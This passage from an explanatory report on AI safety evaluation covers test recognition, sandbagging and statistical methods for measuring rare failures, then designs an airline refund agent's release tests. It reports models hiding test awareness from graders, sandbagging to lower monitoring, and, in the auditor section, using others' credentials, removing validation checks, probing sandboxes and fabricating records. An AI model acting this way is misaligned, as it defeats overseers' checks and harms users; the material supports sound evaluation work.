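These success rates alone don't establish that the wrong guess caused the failure, since a confusing scenario might produce both. To test this, the researchers changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Success rates changed substantially when the agents were told an aim, rising if it was correct and falling if it was wrong. This is the strongest part of the study because it doesn't depend on how well the test cases match the Codex cases.

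Two differences between the experiments may explain why this result seems to conflict with the one for Fable 5.2, where one line about a benchmark was enough to change behaviour. That line also said the benchmark's purpose was to measure agent behaviour, which comes close to stating the correct aim on a task with an obvious forbidden shortcut. The experiments also used different companies' models, so Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive to any mention of a test.

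The warnings test gave the wrong rate, but it still helped to compare models. OpenAI reports that models with better scores on it also tended to do better in real use. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it covers only six models.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme case that Anthropic produced on purpose. The company trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks it could find, including ones that rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on benchmarks but refused when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to comply by adding a prompt saying that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. A test with those features would greatly overstate how often Hacker Opus helps terrorists in ordinary conversations, but it would reveal a real risk for a deployer whose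 own product tells the model that its work will be scored.

### Why silence proves little

The results for GPT-5.2 give developers a reason not to simply discard the transcripts in which a model mentions a test and trust the rest. When asked, GPT-5.2 correctly labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each type of test, but its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in at most 26.8% of attempts at the alignment tests. It may have recognised the test in many of the other attempts without mentioning it.

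The gap between the two figures doesn't prove that GPT-5.2 had recognised the test before it was asked, because asking "is this a test?" draws its attention to a possibility it might never have considered. The true share of attempts in which it recognised a test probably lies between the two figures, but neither measure can show where.

Later training can also stop a model from mentioning that it is being tested without stopping it from recognising the test. In OpenAI's study of o3, mentions of alignment testing rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of reinforcement learning that taught skills. This stage came before any safety training and contained no alignment tests. Reasoning about a grader may have appeared anyway because it is useful whenever a grader assigns the reward. Hobbhahn reports that some models also search for files with names like grader.py.

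Alignment training then had different effects on different tests. In one, where the model is tempted to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of attempts between the end of skills training and the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another, where the model learns that a high score will have unwelcome consequences for it, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

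The log result may be a success, but OpenAI says it has two possible explanations. The model could have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it could have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. The company is still working on ways to tell these apart. It is also wary of training directly against metagaming in the written reasoning, because a model could satisfy that training by hiding the thought instead of dropping it.

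Mentions of being tested are hard to count even when they are there. OpenAI noticed only after extensive manual reading that its models had begun to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever graded them. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), a human checked an automatic judge on 50 samples. The two agreed on 47 about whether there was any sign of awareness. But of the 18 samples that the judge flagged for awareness of the evaluation's intent, the human confirmed only 14. The judge's weakness on intent matters because much depended on the guessed aim in the Codex comparison.

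Anthropic draws a similar conclusion in its 2026 Risk Report. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and may also understand more about how it monitors them. It is particularly concerned about sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test. A model could do this on a person's instructions, to improve its chances of release, or to reduce how closely it is monitored. For example, a chat assistant that sandbagged a chemistry test might reach customers with weaker filters than its real abilities call for.

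After release, a model that behaves well mainly because it expects someone to check may behave worse for a customer whose privacy settings suggest that nobody keeps the logs. OpenAI raises this as a risk but does not report having seen it. In a sample of production ChatGPT traffic, its reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of the model's turns, and none of those cases showed awareness of the deployment environment.

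### What realistic tests achieve

The most direct remedy is to build tests from real work. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue real ChatGPT conversations, its rates on all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in actual use. On traditional alignment tests, its rate of metagaming was more than 500 times the rate in use. The model is occasionally suspicious of real users too, so a good simulation only has to bring suspicion down to that rate.

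This is a large improvement, and it makes test recognition much less of a concern in forecasts of everyday chat failures. Those forecasts still had sizeable errors, so this kind of realism is not enough to make a forecast accurate.

Agents are harder to test realistically because their simulated tools can give the test away, as OpenAI cautioned in December 2026. For example, an agent might add a line to a file, reopen the file and find the line missing. That would be strange in a real system, but it may happen in a simulation because the model simulating the file system failed to preserve the change.

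OpenAI also expects the problem to get worse with each generation, because stronger models notice inconsistencies that earlier ones missed. A judge based on GPT-5.4 could not tell OpenAI's best simulated coding sessions from real ones, but a later model might. Developers therefore need to repeat the check with the model they are about to release, and preferably with a judge at least as capable as that model.

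Rare and serious situations are difficult to test for a different reason, which is that the situation itself can look like a set-up. An everyday request for help with a refund letter gives a model no sign that it is being tested, but an unguarded password that turns up just when an agent needs one gives some sign, however realistic the file system is. OpenAI lists several cues that stronger models pick up on, including obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A tester can hide such an obstacle among hundreds of ordinary steps, or copy one from a real incident, but it will still be unusual, and that may reveal the test.

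Anthropic now also builds test scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure. It calls its measures of evaluation awareness imperfect and does not intend to rely on realism alone. Outside testers generally lack such private data, but they can still use Hsu and Arnesen's method: run the same task with the correct aim stated, with a wrong aim stated and with no aim stated. If the score changes a lot between these versions, it depends heavily on what the model takes the test to be about, and a deployer should not treat it as a failure rate.

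## How much testing would show that a serious failure is rare?

Even a test in which the model behaves exactly as it would for customers can be too small to show that serious failures are rare. If a model has no serious failures in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, its true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. In a product the size of ChatGPT, that rate would mean more than a million serious failures a week.

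### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that a model fails in one conversation. If conversations are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To turn a clean result into a limit on p, testers ask how high p would have to be for that result to be surprising, and by convention they draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

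For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three and describe 3/n as an upper limit with 95% confidence.

| Limit to support | Clean trials needed | Failures a week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 12,000 |
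| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 120 |

The last column assumes 1.2 billion conversations a week, one for each ChatGPT user.

A sample much smaller than the table requires will usually look clean even if the problem is real. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a chance of

1 − 0.9999999^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

of appearing at all in a sample of 1 million.

OpenAI's work on deployment simulation used a limit of this kind. Before looking at GPT-5.4's results, Williams and colleagues registered the prediction that any new misaligned behaviour would occur in less than about 0.003% of ChatGPT replies, the limit that 100,000 replies without such behaviour would support.

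A single failure in n trials raises the upper limit considerably, to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n. With one failure, a tester would need about 474,000 trials in total to support a limit of 1 in 100,000. If the developer then fixes the fault, the earlier trials apply only to the old model, and the count for the new one starts again from zero.

Testing for several kinds of failure also takes more trials. If 20 kinds each occur at a rate of 3/n, on average one of them will not appear in n trials. A tester who wants 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold needs about twice as many trials.

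### When the grader makes mistakes

Reading 300,000 conversations by hand would take too long, so a model usually does the grading. If the grader catches a share r of real failures and wrongly flags a share f of good replies, then

measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p).

If the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a grader with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 9 real failures per 100,000 replies and wrongly flags about 100 good ones. The measured rate is then about 109 per 100,000, nearly 11 times the true rate. Wrong flags outnumber right ones because failures are rare, as happens with filters when harmful requests are rare.

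In principle, the tester can solve the equation for p:

p = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f).

But for rare failures, this correction is accurate only if the tester knows f very precisely. If the real false-positive rate is 0.11% and the tester believes it is 0.10%, the corrected failure rate is about 21 per 100,000, twice the true rate.

Checking flags by hand works better. In a sample of 1 million replies, this grader would flag about 1,090. A person could read a random 400 of them. If 33 turn out to be real failures, the rate of confirmed failures is

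109 × 33/400 ≈ 9 per 100,000.

This removes the false positives without requiring an estimate of f. The remaining error comes from failures that the grader missed. About 10 would be among the unflagged replies, so a person would have to read roughly 100,000 replies to find each one. Testers therefore usually estimate recall, the share of failures that the grader catches, on a "gold set" of replies that experts have already labelled. If the grader catches 90% of the failures there, dividing the confirmed rate of 9 per 100,000 by 0.9 gives the true rate of 10 per 100,000. The less the failures in the gold set resemble those that customers meet, the less reliable this estimate is.

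Imperfect recall also raises the number of clean replies the rule of three requires. With 90% recall, showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 333,000 clean replies instead of 300,000. If the grader can't recognise some kind of failure at all, no number of clean replies will show that such failures are rare.

OpenAI's graders must produce far fewer false positives than the one in this example. In the simulation of GPT-5.4, the grader for calculator hacking flagged 1.7 replies per 100,000, so its false-positive rate can't be much higher than that. Its recall is harder to judge from outside OpenAI. Williams and colleagues say that they validated their graders but that the graders may be imperfect.

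### Why 300,000 replies may count as 6,000

The rule of three also assumes that each trial provides new information. A tester can produce 300,000 replies by writing 3,000 prompts and running each one 100 times. But if a model answers a prompt safely 99 times, the hundredth answer will probably be safe too, and it reveals little about how the model would answer prompts outside the test.

Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If each prompt gets m replies, and results for the same prompt have a correlation of ρ, then

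effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With n = 300,000, m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 5,900. Finding no failures would then support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 2,000, rather than 1 in 100,000. The formula was designed for averages, so it is only a guide when failures are very rare.

In the stress test mentioned earlier, which drew 9,000 responses per model from 90 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate would depend heavily on how related the responses to each prompt were. If they were independent, 9,000 responses without a failure would support a limit of 0.03%. If responses to the same prompt always had the same outcome, the test would amount to 90 trials and support a limit of only 3.3%.

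Paraphrases cause a milder version of the problem. A language model asked for 10,000 customer complaints may produce many versions of the same few situations. Real traffic has clusters too, since thousands of users may copy a popular prompt or face the same outage on the same day. A tester can reduce the overlap by sampling one reply per conversation and one conversation per user over a long enough period.

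### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

Most random conversations have almost no chance of containing a serious failure, so reading them is an inefficient way to find one. A tester can sample risky conversations more often and then correct for the oversampling.

Suppose a log of 1 million conversations contains 100 failures. A classifier marks 10,000 conversations as risky, and those contain 80 of the failures. A uniform sample of 10,000 conversations from the whole log would contain one failure on average. If the tester instead samples 5,000 of the risky conversations and 5,000 of the remaining 990,000, the risky half will contain about 40 failures.

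To estimate the true rate, the tester counts each failure as 1 divided by the chance that its conversation would be sampled. A risky conversation had a 1 in 2 chance, so each failure found there counts as 2. An ordinary conversation had a 1 in 198 chance, so a failure found there would count as 198. The 40 failures were all in risky conversations, so they count as 80, or 8 per 100,000 conversations.

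The true rate is 10 per 100,000, but about nine times in ten the estimate is 8, because the sample contains none of the 20 failures that the classifier overlooked. When the sample does contain one, the estimate jumps to about 28. The estimate is correct on average, but in a single run it is usually slightly too low and occasionally much too high.

Setting a firm upper limit on the failure rate takes more testing. By the rule of three, 5,000 ordinary conversations without a failure show only that the failure rate in such conversations is below 0.06%, which still allows about 59 failures per 100,000 conversations overall. Weighted sampling can therefore greatly improve an estimate without ruling out a higher rate among the conversations that the classifier labeled safe.

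OpenAI has developed a tool for the first part of this work, LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and a logistic classifier turns that list into a probability. LASER combines these classifiers with reasoning models to identify high-value data for safety evaluation. The word "recursively" suggests a loop in which the reasoning model labels some conversations, the classifier learns from the labels, and its scores determine what the reasoning model reads next. Testers can estimate a failure rate from conversations chosen this way only if they know each one's chance of selection and reweight accordingly; otherwise, LASER can only help them find conversations worth examining.

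*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes the complete procedure for content on an online platform. The platform's team uses risk scores from its enforcement models to guide random sampling, has a language model label the sampled items, and reweights the results. The team never uses the scores as labels or to exclude items, and it continually checks the labels against a gold set. Labelling was about 15 times faster than human review alone and cost less than a tenth as much, at comparable quality. This was fast enough for the platform to measure prevalence daily. The published savings come from the labelling, not the weighted sampling.

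The benefit of weighting depends on how well the risk score separates good conversations from bad ones. In the example above, failures are about 400 times as common in the risky group as elsewhere. Real signals can be much weaker. OpenAI found that ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec. A signal this weak helps reviewers decide what to read, but it would not make a one-in-a-million failure much easier to measure.

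### Making a rare answer common

The same idea can measure how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular request. The tester draws answers from a different model that gives the harmful answer more often, then weights each one by

probability under the real model ÷ probability under the other model.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. Suppose the real model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and an unsafe version gives it half the time. Of 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful. Each harmful answer gets a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002, so the average over all 500 is 0.0001, the real model's rate. If all 500 answers had come from the real model, most likely none would have been harmful.

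*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested this with deliberately unsafe versions of the target models. For most requests in StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, its estimates from 1,000 samples agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the paper reports needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and estimating rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. These comparisons can't confirm estimates of much lower rates, because at a rate of 1 in 100,000, even 10,000 ordinary samples would usually contain no failure.

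An estimate of this kind can be far too low if the unsafe version rarely gives the particular harmful answers that the real model gives. A related problem appears when researchers search for inputs that trigger a rare output. Wu and Hilton (2024), of the Alignment Research Center, found that importance sampling outperformed extrapolation from a model's internal activity, but they tested only small models and a single word-piece of output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets, the search often finds no triggering input and the estimate is zero, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

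*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need a second one. The method pauses the model partway through its answers, uses the model's internal activity to find unfinished answers that look likely to end in the rare failure, and puts more of the testing effort into those. In weighted-ensemble methods generally, when the tester copies an unfinished answer four times, each copy gets a quarter of its weight, so the copying doesn't inflate the final estimate. Liu and colleagues report that the method is more efficient than ordinary sampling on both small and large models. The tester needs access to the model's internals, so a deployer that uses a closed model through an API can't run the method.

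### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test with no failures may still contain near misses, which can help forecast what a larger number of requests would produce. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start by measuring each request's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. For example, a jailbreak that seems to fail may work once in 10,000 attempts.

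They then look at how quickly this probability rises among the riskiest requests. The figures below are invented.

| Share of requests at least this risky | Chance of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The measured chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third when requests become ten times rarer. The forecast assumes that it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold drop in frequency.

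The actual method converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that among the highest scores

ln(share of requests scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They then set the share to 1/n to get the score they expect from the riskiest of n requests, and convert that score back to a probability.

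To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model generate 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used as few as 100 of the requests to forecast results for as many as 90,000. They tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forecasts of the riskiest request's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were that close.

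The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Developers should worry more about underestimates than overestimates, because an underestimate may lead them to release a model that needed more work.

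The forecasts also assume that the test requests come from the same source as the later ones and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues generated both sets of requests with the same prompt, so their results don't show how well the method would work on a real product's changing traffic. With only ten scores, chance can shift the fitted line, and a small test may omit the most dangerous kind of request. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate but misses the same information when it is worded differently.

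In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate from a less safe model instead of from riskier requests. At each token, a model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The method mixes the logits of two versions:

mixed logit = (1 − α) × safe model's logit + α × less safe model's logit.

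With α near 1, failures are common enough to count. The tester lowers α step by step and extends the trend to α = 0, which is the real model. If failures occur in 10% of answers at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.4 and 0.1% at 0.2, the forecast for the real model is 0.01%. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this took 30 times fewer attempts than ordinary sampling. The researchers observed this trend but did not derive it, and they say it may not hold in other settings. The method also needs a less safe version of the model, which a developer usually has from an earlier stage of training but its customers don't.

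### Sending an agent to look for failures

All these methods start with requests that someone has already collected or generated. OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which try to make another AI model misbehave. An auditor can change the task and the environment, and use the model's response to plan its next attempt. OpenAI gives these agents a lot of computing power and uses them for failures that are too rare to appear in routine traffic or too serious to risk in a live product.

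The auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and removing validation checks that stood in the way. In other cases, models tried to get outside a sandbox to recover lost data, or made up replacement records without telling the user. When a finding exposes a gap in its tests, OpenAI validates it and turns it into a fixed test that it can run on later models. It also uses the provoked failures to check whether its safeguards would have detected and contained them.

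One confirmed case shows that a failure is possible, even if 300,000 other conversations were clean, so a clean record of that size cannot rule a failure out. However, an auditor that finds one failure in 10,000 attempts has not shown that customers would see it at a rate of 1 in 10,000, because the auditor chose its attempts and learned from each one. Customers might meet the conditions that caused the failure every day or never.

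*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) compares ordinary replies in an automated audit with replies that the researchers steered towards a bad behaviour by changing the model's token probabilities. Matching the score of one steered reply took between 11 and 898 ordinary replies. Two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B, had almost the same ordinary score for political bias, 28% and 27%, but matching a steered reply took 63 ordinary replies for one and 491 for the other. A developer that ranked these models by audit score would learn little about which one produces the worst replies more often.

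A developer can estimate how often a failure occurs by combining the two approaches. Once an auditor has found that agents sometimes fabricate lost records, the developer can write a grader for that behaviour and run it on a random sample of ordinary sessions. If the grader finds no cases in 300,000 independent sessions, fabrication is probably rarer than 1 in 100,000 sessions in current use.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. OpenAI plans to make auditing a core source of evidence for its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An audit that finds no failure supports such an argument only to the extent that the auditor would have found a failure if one existed. The developer could test this by planting known faults in a copy of the model and counting how many the auditor finds, though real faults may be harder to find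 than planted ones.

None of these methods limits what a determined attacker can achieve. A prompt that appears once in 10 million ordinary conversations might work every time for someone who knows it, and that person can share it. An attacker whose prompt works only once in 10,000 attempts can automate the attempts. The differing results of the two outside tests of Claude Fable 5's filters suggest that human searches have the same limitation as automated ones.

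## What would a rigorous evaluation before release cover?

A large enough sample is only one part of an evaluation. The team also has to decide which product it is testing, which failures matter, how many of each it can accept, and what it will do if the product fails. A rigorous evaluation settles all of this before anyone sees a result. It then continues after release, when customers' conversations show whether the forecasts were right. The steps, in order, are to

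1. record the exact configuration and its intended use;
2. list the failures that matter, with a tolerable rate for each;
3. choose a test for each failure;
4. fix the results that would block release;
5. test the whole deployed system;
6. make the decision, with a written argument for it;
7. release in stages, with monitoring and a way to stop;
8. compare the forecasts with what happened.

Most of these steps appear in at least one of two accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI published in November 2026.

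### What Anthropic and OpenAI recommend

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains how to make a single measurement trustworthy. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm, rather than how skilled it is. According to Ryan, Anthropic's priorities are to define the behaviour before testing it, check AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty so that readers can tell an improvement from noise. Anthropic also wants developers to document the test's configuration, because small choices, such as the order of answers in a multiple-choice question, can change a score.

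Anthropic recommends testing models in conversations that develop over several turns. According to Business Standard, one AI model plays the user and reacts to each answer, and the tested model fails the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate. In Anthropic's example, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an effort to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, so a test that grades replies separately could miss the scam.

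OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* deals more with what happens if a measurement turns out to be wrong. It describes four layers of protection:

- alignment, which makes the model behave as intended;
- sandboxes and security controls, which limit what the model can reach;
- blocking safeguards, which stop dangerous requests and actions;
- monitoring, which finds misbehaviour so that people can intervene.

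If one layer fails, the others should prevent the harm, reduce it or raise an alarm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains how OpenAI relies on the layers differently at three stages. During research, OpenAI depends on sandboxes and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When employees start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet, Slack and the company's code, so alignment, filters and monitoring matter more. After public release, OpenAI adds investigations that look for misuse across several accounts. Before each new stage, the model must pass a safety review that also covers its safeguards.

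Anthropic and OpenAI both treat a good score as incomplete evidence and prefer to judge whole conversations or tasks. Both also tightened their test environments after incidents. Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models offline.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ somewhat on how to judge an agent. Anthropic advises grading what an agent produced more than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author did not expect. OpenAI also monitors the steps, because of the failures it saw in its long-running model. For a refund agent, the team can combine both approaches by allowing steps in any order but failing any run that includes a forbidden step, such as paying someone without checking their identity.

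The evidence for these practices is uneven. Testing long conversations clearly matters, since Tang and colleagues found many more failures by turn 25 than by turn 5. The faults in Grok and Claude Code are good evidence for testing the whole product. The case for reviews between stages rests more on judgement. They seem sensible, but it is hard to measure how many incidents they prevent, because developers are unlikely to skip them for a comparable model to find out.

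### Defining the agent and its tolerable errors

Suppose the airline's support agent can read customers' accounts and refund up to $100 per booking. The figures for this airline are illustrative. The airline first records what it is testing: the model version, the system prompt, the filters, the tools and their permissions, and the platform that runs the model. It also records the intended use, such as helping logged-in customers in English with existing bookings. If it later opens the chat to people who haven't logged in, the old results won't cover them.

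The airline then needs a tolerable rate for each failure. Suppose it handles 20,000 conversations a week, of which 2,000 ask for a refund, and an average wrong refund costs $60. If 1% of refund decisions are wrong, the weekly cost is

2,000 × 0.01 × $60 = $1,200.

The airline might accept this if its human staff make as many mistakes. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends considering this marginal risk, the risk a system adds compared with the existing alternative. It also says absolute risk may be the better measure in some cases. Disclosure of customers' data is probably one of them, because the airline owes each customer privacy however careless its staff have been.

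Suppose 20 conversations a week include an attempt to see someone else's data, whether by a fraudster or by a traveller asking about his wife's flight. That is about 1,000 attempts a year, so a limit of 0.1% on the share that succeed would allow about one disclosure a year.

The airline can rely more on limiting its agent's permissions than an AI laboratory can, because the agent needs so few. If the lookup tool returns only the logged-in customer's account, the agent can't reveal the rest of the database, even if it misbehaves. It could still reveal private details from that account, such as a companion's passport number on a shared booking.

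### A test for each failure

The percentages in this table are the 95% upper confidence limits that a pass would support. They assume independent trials and apply only to cases like the ones tested.

| Requirement | Failure | Test | Trials | Threshold | Response to a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay exactly what the policy allows | Wrong refund: wrong amount, wrong person, or no payment when one is due | Simulated customers; code checks the payments | 1,500 | At most 8 failures (below 1%) | Delay release; send doubtful cases to staff |
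| Protect other customers' data | Reveals any private detail about someone else | Honest and dishonest requests for other people's data | 3,000 | No failures (below 0.1%) | Block release; restrict the lookup tool |
| Resist prompt injection | Obeys text planted in a receipt or email | Planted instructions, five tries each | 300 attacks | No attack works on any try (below 1%) | Remove the permission that the attack used |
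| Avoid over-refusal | Refuses or hands over a request it should handle | Random past requests that staff fulfilled | 1,000 | At most 20 failures (below 3%) | Adjust the prompt or filter, then repeat the first three tests |
| Follow policy in long conversations | Breaks policy on any turn | Simulated customers who argue for up to 25 turns | 300 | At most 3 failures (below 3%) | Hand over to staff earlier |
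| Cope with tool outages | Claims a refund that never happened, or pays twice | Payment service fails in several ways | 300 | No failures (below 1%) | Fix the payment code; pause refunds during outages |

The threshold for wrong refunds is at most 8 failures in 1,500 trials because an agent with a true rate of 1% is unlikely to produce so few. It would produce 15 on average, so a result of 14 could easily come from an agent that is worse than the limit. The test will also fail some good agents by chance. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about a third of the time, so the airline should aim for a rate much lower than its limit or run more trials.

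In the wrong-refund test, a model plays a customer with a particular booking and complaint, and the agent works on a copy of the airline's systems. When the conversation ends, code checks who received money and how much. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent also checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, explained the result clearly and finished within ten turns.

Anthropic recommends giving partial credit to an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund, because it is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress, but for the release decision the airline should count wrong refunds separately, so that a high score for clear explanations can't offset them.

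The prompt-injection test should run with every safeguard on, since that is the product customers will use. A second run without the filters would show how much of the resistance comes from the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends evaluating both the system and the model, and varying the wording of prompts, because small changes in a prompt can change a score a lot. If the agent resists only because a filter recognises the planted text, an attacker who rewords that text may succeed.

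Besides the random sample, the over-refusal test needs a smaller set of legitimate requests that look suspicious, with results reported separately. For example, a customer whose bank replaced a lost card may need a refund sent to the new one.

The outage test covers duplicate refunds, which both the model and the filters may miss. A payment service can pay a refund and then lose its connection before confirming it. The agent then gets an error, tries again and pays twice. Engineers usually prevent this by giving each refund a unique number, so that the payment service can recognise the second request as a repeat. The agent also has to tell the customer that it can't yet confirm whether the refund went through.

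### Checking the tests themselves

Poor tests can make a good agent look bad. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the listed answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed the faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. This is strong evidence for checking the tests, although some of the gain may have come from the new harness.

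Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently give the same verdict. It also recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove that the task is possible. If two of the airline's supervisors disagree about whether a missed connection qualifies for a refund, the airline needs to clarify its policy before testing the agent on it.

Each trial should also start from a clean copy of the system. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records that earlier trials had left behind. In the airline's test, a refund left over from one trial could make the agent correctly refuse the next customer, which the grader would record as an error.

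Code can check a payment, but only a person or a model can judge whether an explanation was clear. Business Standard reports that, according to Anthropic, an AI grader may rate a reply containing harmful information as safe because it also contains a warning. Anthropic suggests using a separate grader for each quality, letting the grader answer "Unknown", and comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. The airline could have two employees label the same 200 conversations and see whether the grader disagrees with them more than they disagree with each other.

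Anthropic also distinguishes observing a behaviour from testing what caused it. The tests in the table only do the first. To find out whether a new prompt reduced wrong refunds, the airline has to run the same cases with the old and new prompts, keeping everything else the same. Comparing last month's refunds with this month's would mix the effect of the prompt with any changes in what customers asked for.

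### Setting thresholds before seeing results

A team that sees 11 wrong refunds before setting a threshold may find reasons to accept 11. Writing the threshold down before testing makes that harder, though the team must still judge how much harm is acceptable.

Developers do not always state their thresholds so clearly. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reviews Anthropic's tests for biological risk. He agrees with the company that its new model had not crossed the next threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it, and describes these assessments as "a function of vibes". Anthropic could reasonably reply that no single number captures whether a model helps experts to develop a weapon. The airline has less reason to leave its threshold unclear, because it can count wrong refunds.

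A fixed threshold provides less protection if the team keeps trying until the agent passes. Suppose an inadequate agent has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the team makes five changes that do nothing, and tests the agent on fresh cases after each one, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Using the same cases each time can be worse, because the team may fit the prompt to those cases without improving the agent on other cases. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises this problem about the Claude 4 system card, which describes Anthropic running the same evaluations on many versions of a model during training and using the results to guide that training. Any model released this way will mostly pass the tests, because the developer kept working on it until it did, so passing is much weaker evidence that the model is aligned.

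The airline can reduce the problem by tuning the agent on one set of cases and keeping another set for the release decision. If the agent fails the second set and the team studies those failures to fix it, the team needs new cases for the next decision. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests revealing some of a published test's prompts so that outsiders can judge their quality, and hiding the rest so that they don't end up in training data.

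### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Even if the agent passes all six tests, someone still has to explain why this makes it safe enough to release. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers usually don't explain why their results, which often seem strong, indicate safety. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading a safety evaluation like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support.

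A safety case puts that explanation in writing. It states a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. The airline's main claim might be that this version of the agent is safe enough to refund up to $100 per booking to logged-in customers. The smaller claims could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't refund more than $100 per booking | Code that keeps a running total, and tests of that code | Another route to the money |
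| Fewer than 1% of refund decisions are wrong | 1,500 simulated cases | Real customers ask for different things |
| The agent protects other people's data | Restricted lookup tool and 3,000 attempts | A kind of shared booking that nobody tested |
| Staff can stop refunds within minutes | Timed drills | Monitoring fails to notice the fault |
| The list of failures is complete enough | Review by support staff and fraud specialists | A failure that nobody imagined |

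The table shows which claims depend on measurement, which depend on judgement, and how they support each other. If the second claim is wrong, the first limits the cost of each mistake, and the fourth limits how long the mistakes continue. But nothing in the table limits the harm from a disclosure of data, because the airline can't take the information back. That is a good reason to demand more evidence for the third claim.

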